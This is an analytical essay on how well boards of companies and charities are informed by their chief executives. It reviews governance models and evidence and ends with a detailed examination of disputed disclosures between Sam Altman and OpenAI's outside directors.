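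The two models reach different conclusions because the chief executive already has the facts in Adams and Ferreira's, but decides which facts anyone will collect in Gregor and Michaeli's. A hospital's chief executive knows how crowded her emergency department is, so Adams and Ferreira's model fits that case reasonably well. Gregor and Michaeli's fits better if she proposes a treatment that no hospital has tried and picks the consultants who will assess it.

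### Which assumptions hold for a charity

Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that the chief executive can tell the truth or stay silent, but cannot lie. This assumption may not matter much with a friendly board, since a lie would lead the directors to study the wrong projects and spoil the advice she wants. It matters more with a board above the independence threshold. If she stays silent, the board at least knows that it has heard nothing, but a plausible false answer would leave it just as ignorant and less likely to worry. The assumption is no safer for a charity.

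Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board cannot punish a chief executive for keeping quiet. They argue in a footnote that directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what to ask for, and that a chief executive who says nothing may have nothing to report. Both points apply at least as strongly to unpaid charity trustees who meet once a quarter. But directors can require reports on a kind of event without knowing whether one has happened. A board could insist on hearing about every regulator's letter, every new product, and every outside investment that the chief executive holds in a supplier. It could treat any omission as a serious breach, though it would still have to discover the omission, probably from somebody else.

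The assumption that owners choose the board is doubtful even for companies. Adams and Ferreira concede that shareholders may have little say, and assume that pressure from large investors and the threat of a takeover will push boards towards the best design. A charity without shareholders faces neither. Where directors pick their own successors, nobody outside the boardroom decides how independent the board is, and a chief executive with influence over nominations may choose the level that suits her. A friendly charity board is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged the chief executive's candour to be worth the loss of control.

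*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) divides directors into monitors, who uncover what the chief executive knows, and advisers, who contribute their own ideas. It finds that a strongly biased chief executive who picks the board may want more monitors than the owners would. A board full of monitors has few ideas of its own, so it is more willing to leave decisions to her.

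Companies can also reduce a chief executive's bias by paying her in shares. Adams and Ferreira assume that owners have already reduced the bias this way as much as they can. A charity has no shares of its own to give, so it may start with a wider gap between what its chief executive wants and what its mission requires.

### Boards whose job is restraint

Some boards exist largely to restrain management. The directors of a nonprofit parent, for instance, may have to stop a profitable project because it conflicts with the charity's mission. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that even these boards may benefit from directors who are reluctant to interfere. Such directors can end up overruling the chief executive more often than fully independent ones, because they know when it is worth doing. In the worked example with b = 8, the friendly board at the threshold knows everything and takes over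 about 1% of the time. The fully independent board does so only 0.25% of the time if the chief executive withholds information from it.

The argument applies only to facts on which the chief executive wants advice. The formula's numerator, V0 − V1, is the value of that advice to her. If it is zero and she values control at all highly, the threshold is also zero, and she will not inform any board that might act. She may well want help in deciding how fast to expand, but she is unlikely to want help with a conflict of interest or a safety rule that she has decided to ignore, and a board most needs to know about these if it is to restrain her. Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance*, add that what principals learn may lead them to dismiss a manager, which is far worse for the manager than losing one decision. A friendly board could therefore hear a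 great deal about strategy and wrongly conclude that it was hearing everything.

Friendlier directors also stop helping when the chief executive's aims are far from the board's. Under the formula for N, advice carries no information once g reaches 0.25, and the threshold again falls to zero. (A footnote in the 2005 draft gives the limit as 1/12, which does not match the formula.) Baldenius and colleagues likewise recommend an unbiased board when the chief executive has a very strong bias. A charity has some reason to want friendlier directors if it expects its management to share the mission and differ only over details, but much less reason if it was founded on the suspicion that commercial pressure will pull management away from the mission.

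A chief executive's incentive to withhold information also depends on what the board does when it hears nothing. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a silent chief executive usually gets her way. If the board instead rejected every project it did not understand, she would lose the project by staying silent. Harris and Raviv describe laboratory experiments by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which insiders wanted every project to go ahead, the average project lost money, and uninformed outsiders had a veto. In theory the outsiders might have blocked everything, but in the great majority of cases only the good projects went through. Harris and Raviv suspect that the veto would have achieved nothing if the average project had been profitable, because the outsiders would then have approved everything. Refusing by default therefore suits a board that has reason to expect the typical proposal to be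 bad, though it will sometimes lead that board to reject a good one. It also works only on decisions that must come to the board, because a chief executive who can act first and tell the board afterwards loses nothing by staying silent.

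## How much outside directors know: evidence from companies and charities

Economic models of boards assume that outside directors know less than the chief executive. The first researchers to study the size of this gap did so by asking people. Myles Mace, a Harvard business professor, interviewed executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) and concluded that boards did not usually ask discerning questions. Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, in *Pawns or Potentates* (1989), described directors who had ample legal power but little time, relied on the chief executive for most of their information, and were reluctant to criticise him openly. But people may misremember their own work or flatter themselves, so later researchers looked for evidence that did not depend on directors' accounts.

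### Directors' trades in their own companies' shares

American directors and executives must report their trades in their own company's shares. Ravina and Sapienza, in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), used these reports to estimate how much directors know. A director whose purchases go on to beat the market probably knew something that other investors did not, and if her purchases do as well as the executives', she probably knew nearly as much as the executives. The sample covers about 528,000 trades made between 1986 and 2003 by 94,000 people at more than 10,000 companies.

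Executives' share purchases beat the market by 12.1% over the next 180 trading days, about eight and a half months. Independent directors' purchases beat it by about 10%, which suggests that they knew a good deal about their companies.

The difference of 2.1 percentage points comes from comparing independent directors with executives of the same company. Without that adjustment it is 4.8 points, perhaps because independent directors trade more often in companies whose shares do worse. The gap disappeared where shareholders had the strongest rights to hold management to account, and executives' purchases there barely beat the market. Where those rights were weakest, executives' purchases beat the market by 21% and the gap was wider. The average therefore understates the gap in companies with weak shareholder rights, where a well-informed board would be most useful.

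Some of the directors' knowledge seems to come from board work. Independent directors on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, earned 1.9 points more than other independent directors. Those who missed more than a quarter of meetings earned less, though the difference was not statistically significant over every period. Ravina and Sapienza also considered whether executives give directors profitable tips in return for lax monitoring. If so, directors who set executives' pay or choose board candidates should earn the highest returns, since executives have most to gain from pleasing them. The evidence, which they call tentative, favours the explanation that directors learn from board work.

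Executives might share good news freely with directors and hide the bad. To check, Ravina and Sapienza looked at share sales in the 120 trading days before each company's sharpest price falls. Independent directors who sold did about 4% better than the market over 180 trading days when executives were also selling, and 3.3% better when no executive sold, so they were not simply copying the executives. They also beat the market when they sold around the time their companies corrected earlier accounts because of irregularities, although that sample is small.

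These results are the best evidence against the view that executives keep independent directors uninformed. However, only about half of a company's independent directors traded in a given year, and a director who knows nothing may well not trade. Directors can also trade profitably if they know the company's prospects but not the chief executive's conduct. They may know, for example, that orders are falling but not that the chief executive owns part of a supplier.

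A well-timed sale of shares does not show that a director did her job. If she sold because she suspected that the accounts were wrong, she protected her own savings, but trading records cannot show whether she also raised the matter with the board.

### What eleven boards did in their meetings

Minutes provide more direct evidence of what directors do with their information. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes recorded what each person said, and covered 2,459 separate items from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. One of the two researchers read and classified every item.

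| What the boards did | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Discussed supervisory matters, such as audits and financial reports | About two-thirds of items |
| Received only one option to consider | 99% of items |
| Asked for further information or an update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative, such as changing a proposal | 8.1% of items |
| Voted wholly or partly against the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |
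| Did at least one of the last three | 63% of meetings |

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that these boards were "active monitors", but the same figures could support a gloomier reading. With about six items per meeting, a request rate of 8% means roughly one request every two meetings. The rate also varied widely, from 1% of items at one company to 21% at another. The minutes often do not show whether directors received what they asked for, because management may have supplied it later.

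The low rate of opposition is hard to interpret. Directors may have agreed with the chief executive because the proposals were good, or because they knew too little to object. Some disagreements also ended before the vote. At two of the companies, directors wanted large cuts to the proposed budget. One board made its chief executive draw up a new one. At the other company, the chief executive said he regarded the intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original figures.

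Boards rejected or changed only 1% of proposals on business matters, compared with 4.5% of those on personnel and benefits. Boards' dependence on the chief executive for information may explain part of this difference. An outside director can judge whether a pay rise is excessive by comparing it with pay elsewhere, but needs to know the company well to question its choice of business partner. At one company that had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one himself and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

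Two boards that depended on management for cost figures handled nearly identical requests very differently. Each chief executive wanted approval for an expensive early-retirement plan, and directors at both companies asked what it would cost. The first chief executive gave a total without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The second gave detailed figures, but his directors also asked how the company would choose who could retire and what kinds of staff would replace them, and they waited until the next meeting for the answers.

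Another case comes close to the behaviour that economists model. A young chief executive was good at launching projects and finding money for them, but poor at daily operations. He regularly reported operating indicators to the board until they became so bad that he stopped. The directors took many months to agree among themselves that he was wrong for the job. Some of them told him so, and he found a post elsewhere. The public announcement said only that he had accepted a new position and thanked him for his contribution.

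That board had received the indicators before, so it could notice when they stopped. If the chief executive had never reported them, their absence would not have stood out. Even with this advantage, the directors took months to act.

The minutes do not cover private conversations between directors and chief executives, where much of the frank talk may happen. The study also covers just eleven companies from one small country, and the government appointed their directors and paid them only $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active.

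### From one informed director to an informed board

A board can fail even when some of its members are well informed, because a director can sell her shares on her own but needs a majority to dismiss the chief executive. In *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar, Ruth Aguilera and Joel Andrus treat a board as a group that has to obtain, process and share information, and they look for obstacles at the level of the director, the board and the company.

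Aguilera and her colleagues reviewed almost 300 articles from fields including finance, psychology and sociology and identified ten barriers to effective monitoring, according to their summary in FM magazine, *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*. Aguilera told Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that they do not think boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent", and they blame the way boards are set up. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016) concludes that outsiders may expect too much when they ask part-time directors to monitor the daily operations of a large company.

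The argument is persuasive about daily operations, which few directors try to monitor anyway, but less so about rare and serious matters. A board that cannot follow thousands of transactions may still be able to find out whether its chief executive has a conflict of interest. *Are boards designed to fail?* is also a review, so it depends on the quality of the studies it covers and does not measure how often each barrier stops a board from acting.

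The American governance reforms of the early 2000s were meant to strengthen boards, but they may have made it harder for directors to share information. After the reforms, boards delegated more work to committees made up entirely of independent directors. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016), in *Death by Committee?*, found evidence that this hindered communication between independent directors and insiders. They estimate that the delegation caused by the reforms was associated with a 4.1% fall in average Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. A committee without executives can question the auditor freely, but its members lose everyday contact with executives that might have helped them learn what to ask.

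### When adding outside directors helps

Comparing companies with many outside directors to companies with few is a poor way to find out whether outsiders help, because a company in trouble may appoint more of them. Outsiders would then look harmful even if they were doing good. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by using rule changes. New stock exchange rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist only of independent directors, and the exchanges later required most boards to have an independent majority. Companies that did not already comply had to change their boards whether or not they were doing well.

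Duchin and colleagues compared how these companies and those that already complied performed between 2000 and 2005. They also ranked companies by how hard it was for outsiders to learn about them, using the forecasts of stock analysts, who study companies for investors. They assumed that a company was harder to understand if:

- few analysts published forecasts of its earnings;
- those forecasts differed widely;
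- the average forecast turned out to be far from the actual result.

On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference to performance. But the average combined opposite effects, which Tung (2011) describes in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*. The table shows the changes associated with a 10% increase in the share of independent directors, roughly equivalent to replacing one insider on a board of ten.

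| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest to learn about | Quarter hardest to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

In Emerson's terms, analysts are an alternative source of information for directors who would otherwise depend on the chief executive. The results suggest that board independence is valuable when such sources exist and can do harm when they do not. Directors' own expertise did not seem to make up for poor information, since having more financial experts, academics or executives of other companies on the board had no significant effect on performance.

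Tung points out that directors are closer to a company than analysts are. They receive board papers and can question executives, so a board may understand a company that puzzles analysts. Managers can also influence analysts' forecasts by deciding how much guidance to give. The ranking therefore mixes companies whose business is hard to understand with companies whose managers say little. A biotechnology company may be hard for part-time directors to understand even if its chief executive tells them everything. The study shows that information affects whether outside directors help, but not that chief executives were withholding it.

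Companies that were hard to learn about had fewer independent directors, but by one estimate the difference between the top and bottom quarters was only 2.7%. It would have been much larger if companies had fully understood the problem.

### Evidence that independent directors improve information

Duchin and colleagues take a company's openness as given, but independent directors could also make a company more open, either by demanding better reports or because managers must offer better information to recruit them. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012) tested this possibility in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms’ Information Environments?*, also using the change in exchange rules. About 30% of their 1,892 companies did not yet have an independent majority. The average proportion of independent directors rose by 43% in these companies and did not rise in the others.

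Armstrong and colleagues' main measure comes from share dealing. A dealer buys shares at a slightly lower price than he sells them for, and widens the gap if he fears that the buyer or seller knows more than he does. They estimated the part of the gap that comes from this fear, and found that it generally shrank when companies had to add independent directors. Managers also published more frequent and more precise forecasts.

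The exception was companies whose managers were likely to be entrenched, meaning hard to remove. One sign of entrenchment was that many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. In these companies, managers' forecasts became less frequent and less precise after board independence increased. That fits the prediction that a chief executive may tell a more independent board less, though most of the other measures showed no such effect.

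The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues noted that less than 2% of companies had moved between the groups that were easiest and hardest to understand from 2000 to 2005. Many companies could have become somewhat more open while the hardest group stayed the hardest. Independent directors may therefore improve a company's information and still do badly if that information was very poor to begin with.

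Armstrong and colleagues measured the information available to investors, and boards may have learned more or less than investors did. A chief executive could publish better sales forecasts while telling the directors nothing about a dispute with her deputy. But published forecasts also help the board, because directors can compare them with results and ask about any difference.

### Signals from outside the organisation

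Scholars disagree about how a listed company's share price affects the need for independent directors. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States* (2007) that independent directors became more useful as share prices came to carry more information, because they could rely on the market to make up for some of what they did not know about the company.

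In *Board Structure and Price Informativeness* (2011), Daniel Ferreira, Miguel Ferreira and Clara Raposo found instead that companies with more informative share prices had less independent boards. One measure they used was how far a share price moves separately from the wider market, since such movements may reflect news about the company itself. They concluded that an informative price partly replaces monitoring by the board.

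Gordon argues that an informative share price makes independent directors better at their job, while Ferreira and colleagues argue that it makes them less necessary. Charities have no share price, which is a disadvantage on either view. If Gordon is right, their outside directors lack a tool that makes outsiders effective, and if Ferreira and colleagues are right, those directors have more monitoring to do themselves.

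Share prices are not the only signal that charities lack:

| Signal | Listed company | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Changes throughout each trading day | None |
| Analysts | Publish forecasts and compare them with results | Few equivalents; rating services rely heavily on charities' own filings |
| Large owners | Can study the company, question managers, vote and sell | None; large donors may ask for reports, often only on what they funded |
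| Public accounts | Every quarter in the United States | Usually a yearly tax return, published months after the year ends |
| Customers | Can buy elsewhere if the product is poor | Many beneficiaries pay nothing and have no alternative |

Suppose the chief executive of a retailer tells her directors that its new shops are doing well. Analysts visit the shops, find them empty and cut their forecasts, and the share price falls by 15%. The directors may not know who is right, but they know that somebody disagrees with her, and they can ask why. If the chief executive of a charity says the same about its new shelters, the first outside sign of trouble may come a year later, when a foundation refuses to renew a grant.

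Market signals can also mislead boards. Shares in Enron, an American energy company, soared in 2000, but the company collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Tung notes that eleven of its fourteen directors were independent. A share price can only reflect what investors know or suspect, so a board that relies on it may be reassured by the same false accounts that misled investors.

A nonprofit parent with a commercial subsidiary may get something like a share price whenever investors buy into the subsidiary. But that price reflects the profits investors expect, so it might well rise if the chief executive neglected the charity's mission in order to make more money.

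### What surveys of charities have found

Charity directors have no shares to trade, so nobody can repeat Ravina and Sapienza's test on them, and most of the large-scale evidence comes from surveys. Francie Ostrower of the Urban Institute ran the first nationally representative survey of American nonprofit boards, *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), which more than 5,100 organisations answered. Only about half reported that their boards were very active in overseeing finances. Boards tended to be less active in financial oversight and in setting policy when the chief executive had a vote. Chief executives with a vote may discourage questions, or passive boards may be more willing to give them a vote.

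Most respondents to Ostrower's questionnaire were chief executives. They know how often directors ask questions, but they are an unreliable source on what directors fail to find out, particularly if the executives themselves are withholding it.

The *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations*, by Stanford researchers led by David Larcker, drew responses from 924 directors. Of these, 27% did not think their fellow directors had a strong understanding of the organisation's mission and strategy, and 46% had little or no confidence that the data they reviewed fully measured how well the organisation was achieving its mission. The second figure is more troubling, because directors are there to protect a charity's mission. But chief executives were not necessarily hiding anything, since a charity that tries to prevent homelessness, for example, may have no good way to count the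 people who would have lost their homes without it.

BoardSource, an American body that supports nonprofit boards, found in *Leading with Intent* (2021) that only about a third of boards gave high priority to knowledge of the community they served when recruiting members. Directors who knew that community could hear from beneficiaries directly, which would partly make up for the lack of a signal from customers.

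None of these surveys tested directors' knowledge against the facts. Directors may feel well informed because their chief executive is candid or because their chief executive is persuasive, and their answers would be the same in either case. Directors who are dissatisfied with their information may even be better informed than satisfied ones, since they have noticed that something is missing.

Wendy Reid and Johanne Turbide, in *Board/Staff Relationships in a Growth Crisis* (2012), studied Canadian cultural organisations whose boards had trusted their leaders during a period of growth, then discovered in a crisis that they knew too little. The boards became suspicious and took much closer control. These cases suggest that directors may learn how dependent they are only when that dependence is most harmful. But Reid and Turbide chose organisations that had been through a crisis, so their work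 cannot show how many trusting boards never have one.

### How far the company evidence applies to charities

Charities have no analysts and few other independent sources of information, so they should resemble the companies in Duchin and colleagues' study that are hardest to learn about, where adding outside directors worsened performance. But the result may not apply directly to charities, because nobody has ranked them by how hard they are to learn about, and most have no measure of performance as clear as return on assets. The result also concerns replacing insiders with outsiders. Many charity boards already consist almost entirely of outsiders, so their practical choice is how to inform the directors they have.

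Applied to charities, Ravina and Sapienza's findings probably overstate how much boards know. The directors they studied had money at stake, and the median holding among those who owned shares was about $280,000. Directors with larger holdings did slightly better than those with smaller ones, which suggests that a financial stake encourages them to find things out. An unpaid trustee may care just as much about the organisation but has no financial incentive to learn about it, and usually has fewer meetings at which to do so.

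The Israeli minutes may be a better guide to charity boards. The government wholly owned nine of the eleven companies, so those nine had no publicly traded shares, and their directors earned little and did not answer to ordinary shareholders. In these respects they resembled charity boards, although they oversaw commercial businesses and a government department monitored them. A researcher could classify charity minutes in the same way and count how often trustees ask for information. Recording whether they receive it would be more useful still, but this was not possible in the Israeli study.

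## What OpenAI's directors were told and how they learned the rest

Most public information about how OpenAI informed its outside directors comes from the directors themselves. Helen Toner gave the first long account in May 2024 on the TED AI Show podcast. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright, according to the transcript published with Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. The journalist Keach Hagey added detail in 2025 in a Wall Street Journal excerpt from her book about Altman. She had interviewed dozens of insiders, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026.

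Four episodes are specific enough to examine individually: the launch of ChatGPT, a claim about safety approvals, a test in India, and the ownership of an investment fund.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling its outside directors in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the podcast, and Altman has not denied it. She must have meant the directors who did not work for OpenAI, because Altman and Brockman were also on the board.

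Reporters who covered Toner's testimony give two versions of how she learned of the release. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, she saw screenshots on Twitter. Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that she first learned of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. She may have described both, with each outlet reporting only one. In either version, the news did not come from management. Toner had already said in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, that she was cautious in public partly because people might compare her statements and find minor discrepancies.

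The silence did not surprise her. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she testified, adding that it led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". This is awkward for Altman, but also a little awkward for the directors, who may have stopped insisting on better information once they got used to being uninformed. On the podcast, Toner answered that the board had been trying to set up better structures and processes.

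Zilis, who was still a director at the time, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that "the entire board" had raised concerns about the launch going ahead without any communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Her evidence needs more caution than Toner's because she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues also noticed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from her deposition, and one of OpenAI's lawyers sarcastically congratulated her on recovering her "long-lost memories". Still, it would be odd if none of the outside directors had complained. If any did, Altman knew soon after the launch that they expected to hear about such things, which makes any later silence harder to excuse.

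Altman responded in an interview shortly after the podcast. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that checks her claims one by one, quotes him as saying that OpenAI considered ChatGPT a low-key research release and "did not expect what happened to happen". GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been available for about eight months. He also said that management had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan", by which he seems to have meant a general plan leading up to GPT-4. He did not say that he had told the directors about ChatGPT.

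There is good evidence that staff also saw the launch as minor. A report in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened. In an MIT Technology Review interview that Willison also quotes, John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, said he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so mainstream. According to another report quoted there, OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn and reversed course only in November, which would have left at most a few weeks to tell anyone.

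So Altman probably did not hide something he knew was momentous. But he could easily have emailed six people, and directors of a charity concerned with AI safety might reasonably want to know what it is about to release to the public, even if few people are likely to use it. The blog post fairly points out that the silence would clearly be misconduct only if it broke a rule or expectation the board had set, and nobody has made such a rule public. The Atlantic's report also suggests that friends on the safety staff would not have helped the directors much, since some of those staff did not know either.

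### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), that reviewed models before release. It was separate from the board of directors, but the directors relied on it because they could hardly test a language model themselves.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt. Toner reportedly asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one.

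On the podcast, Toner had said only that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. According to the 2024 blog post, this could be a big deal but came with no details. Hagey supplied some, but Toner may well have been one of her sources, in which case the two accounts are not independent. The documents that would settle whether the statement was false are not public. Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly to this claim.

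Even if Toner describes the documents accurately, they may not show that Altman lied. He could have repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken a friendly discussion in the DSB for approval. A similar allegation from a different witness makes an honest mistake somewhat less likely. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the DSB, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

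Musk's lawyers put a version of Murati's allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired at $1,500 an hour. He answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer was asked to assume that Musk's side had the facts right, so his evidence does not help establish what happened. But he seems right that a safe outcome would not make the conduct acceptable. The directors relied on the DSB's approval because they lacked technical knowledge, and a false report of approval would have removed that safeguard without their noticing.

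This is the only one of the four episodes in which a director is known to have checked something management told her. The check worked because Altman's claim was specific and somebody had kept records. If he had said that the safety people were comfortable with GPT-4, Toner would have had no particular record to ask for.

### Microsoft's test in India

Before GPT-4's general release, Microsoft tested it with users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. One of them reportedly heard about the test from an employee after a six-hour board meeting.

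The summaries of Hagey's excerpt differ on when Altman knew about the test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he failed to tell the board about it. If he had agreed to the test, or knew of it by the time of the meeting, he left out something the directors needed to hear. If Microsoft went ahead alone and he found out late, others deserve most of the blame. Mowshowitz believes that the board was right to dismiss Altman, so his wording may be the less charitable of the two. Altman does not seem to have replied publicly about the Indian test either.

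Whoever was responsible, the directors had lost a safeguard without knowing it. A director who believed that every release went through the DSB would have had no reason to ask about India. Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval, although it helped to run the panel, and it had a large financial interest in getting GPT-4 into its products.

Directors might have caught the breach by asking a more general question at every meeting, such as whether anyone had released or tested a model outside the DSB process since the last one. Altman would then have had to disclose the test, lie about it, or admit that he did not know. Without such a question, even a long meeting covers only what somebody thinks to put on the agenda. The directors learned of the breach because one employee met one director and was willing to speak, which is an unreliable way for a board to find out about a safety failure.

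### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In 2021, OpenAI publicly announced the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies that use AI. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the fund. It was worth $175 million, and under this arrangement OpenAI's investors would not receive any of its profits. A director reportedly first heard about the problem at a dinner party.

Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not informed the board of his ownership, while "constantly" presenting himself as an independent director with no financial stake in OpenAI. The evidence for these three claims is uneven.

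OpenAI confirmed in February 2024 that Altman owned the fund. The company said it had wanted to start quickly, that putting the fund in his name was the easiest way to do so given OpenAI's structure, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. By April 2024 he no longer owned the fund.

It is less clear whether Altman had a financial interest in the fund. OpenAI said he had none, and at the trial he testified that he had never received any money from it, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He said he had "temporarily held the gp position" (the general partner runs a fund) because he was the only senior executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences". OpenAI gave a different explanation in 2024, but the two could both be true if the tax problem made his name the easiest choice. OpenAI's denial is more believable because, as the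 blog post notes, the company issued it during an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, when a false statement would have been very risky.

Toner's third claim, about what Altman used to say, is the hardest to check. The blog post reports finding no public statement by him that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his testimony to a Senate committee in 2023 that "I have no equity in OpenAI." At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest through another company. Altman may have gone further in private conversations with directors, but the only evidence for that is Toner's account. Whatever he owned, he could not have been an independent director in the usual sense, because he was the chief executive.

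Even if Altman never stood to profit from the fund, the directors had good reason to want to know who owned it. Its general partner could help decide which start-ups received money under OpenAI's name, and Altman had personally invested in many start-ups. A board cannot manage a conflict of interest that it does not know about. If there was a harmless explanation, it would have been as easy to give in 2021 as in 2024.

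Altman did disclose at least one other conflict. He and Brockman had both invested in Helion, a nuclear energy company with which OpenAI was considering a deal, and they told the board about their investments. That was enough for Zilis, a director, to object that it seemed strange to place a major bet on "a speculative technology". Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. The Helion case partly supports him, and it makes the omission of the fund look more like an oversight than a policy of secrecy.

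### A director who had not tried GPT-4

The directors also missed things that management had not kept from them. In late 2022, OpenAI let selected outsiders try GPT-4 and look for ways to make it misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. One of them, Nathan Labenz, who now hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was alarmed by what he found and told a member of the board. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he writes that the director knew little about GPT-4. The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but did not know how easily users could get round its restrictions and had never used it, though Labenz had already had access for more than two months.

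The director told Labenz that they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it. If that was true, this director did not depend on Altman for a first impression of the model. An hour using it would have been more informative than any demonstration, because whoever gives a demonstration chooses the questions. Altman perhaps should have offered every director an account, but the directors could also have asked for one.

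Labenz's account has limits. It describes one conversation with one unnamed director on a board of about nine, and he published it after Altman's dismissal had made it newsworthy. Other directors may have used the model for weeks. The account is still useful evidence, because Labenz was not on either side of the dispute between Altman and the directors, and his story is unflattering to the board.

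### Silence, inaccurate statements and questions never asked

People have tended to call all of these episodes "lying", though most involve things the directors were not told. The table separates what management allegedly did from what the directors could have done about it.

| Episode | Management's alleged failure | What directors could have asked | Support for the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
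| ChatGPT | Silence before a launch | What will the public be able to use before our next meeting? | Strong: two directors testified to it, and Altman has not denied it |
| GPT-4 features | An inaccurate statement about approvals | Toner did ask, and got the documents | Moderate: Hagey's reporting, based on documents that are not public |
| Test in India | Silence about a breach of the DSB process | Has anyone tested or released a model without DSB approval? | Moderate: Hagey's reporting, with doubt about when Altman knew |
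| Startup Fund | Silence about who owned it | Who owns the fund, and who receives its profits? | Strong on Altman's ownership, weaker on what he told the board |

The questions on the right are much easier to write now than they were in 2022, but three of them are fairly ordinary. A board that routinely asked those three would not have needed an inside source, provided it got honest answers.

The most serious allegation of a false statement is that Altman lied to other directors to push Toner off the board. Toner says he did this after she published a research paper in October 2023 that he thought unfair to OpenAI. According to Hagey's account, as relayed by Mowshowitz, Altman told Ilya Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should go. When other directors asked McCauley, she called the claim that she wanted Toner removed "absolutely false", according to a New York Times report quoted in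 the blog post. An earlier Wall Street Journal report said, more mildly, that Altman had left one director with a misleading perception of another's view. In a general reply to Toner's podcast, Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

If the allegation is true, Altman's conduct is hard to explain by a heavy workload or a judgment about what was worth reporting. It was also unusually easy to detect. Altman knew far more than the directors about GPT-4, but this matter concerned their own opinions. They found the discrepancy by comparing notes, which they could do without the cooperation of anyone at the company.

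Toner argued that the incidents formed a pattern. She said Altman could give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for each one, but after years of this the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. McCauley testified similarly, describing "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and saying that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust him.

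The four episodes in the table are stronger evidence of deception together than any one of them is alone. If each had a 60% chance of being innocent and they were unrelated, the chance that all four were innocent would be only about 13%. But they were probably related. An overworked chief executive who rarely thought about his board would repeatedly fail to tell it things without meaning to deceive anyone. Directors also tend to remember the occasions when they were left out, and nobody has counted the times Altman told them what they needed to know. The pattern is therefore better evidence that he did not keep the board properly informed than that he set out to mislead it.

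Whether the chief executive was careless or dishonest may not have mattered much to the directors' own position. Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company" and said that being unable to trust his word was "totally impossible". The directors had found out about particular things from Twitter, an employee and a dinner party, but none of these could replace the regular reports from management that they depended on.

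She may also have told the public most of what she can. In the 2025 interview, she said that confidentiality still limited her, but that the remaining material was "almost like boring detail" and would not dramatically change the picture. She is probably right that nothing far worse lies behind the known episodes.

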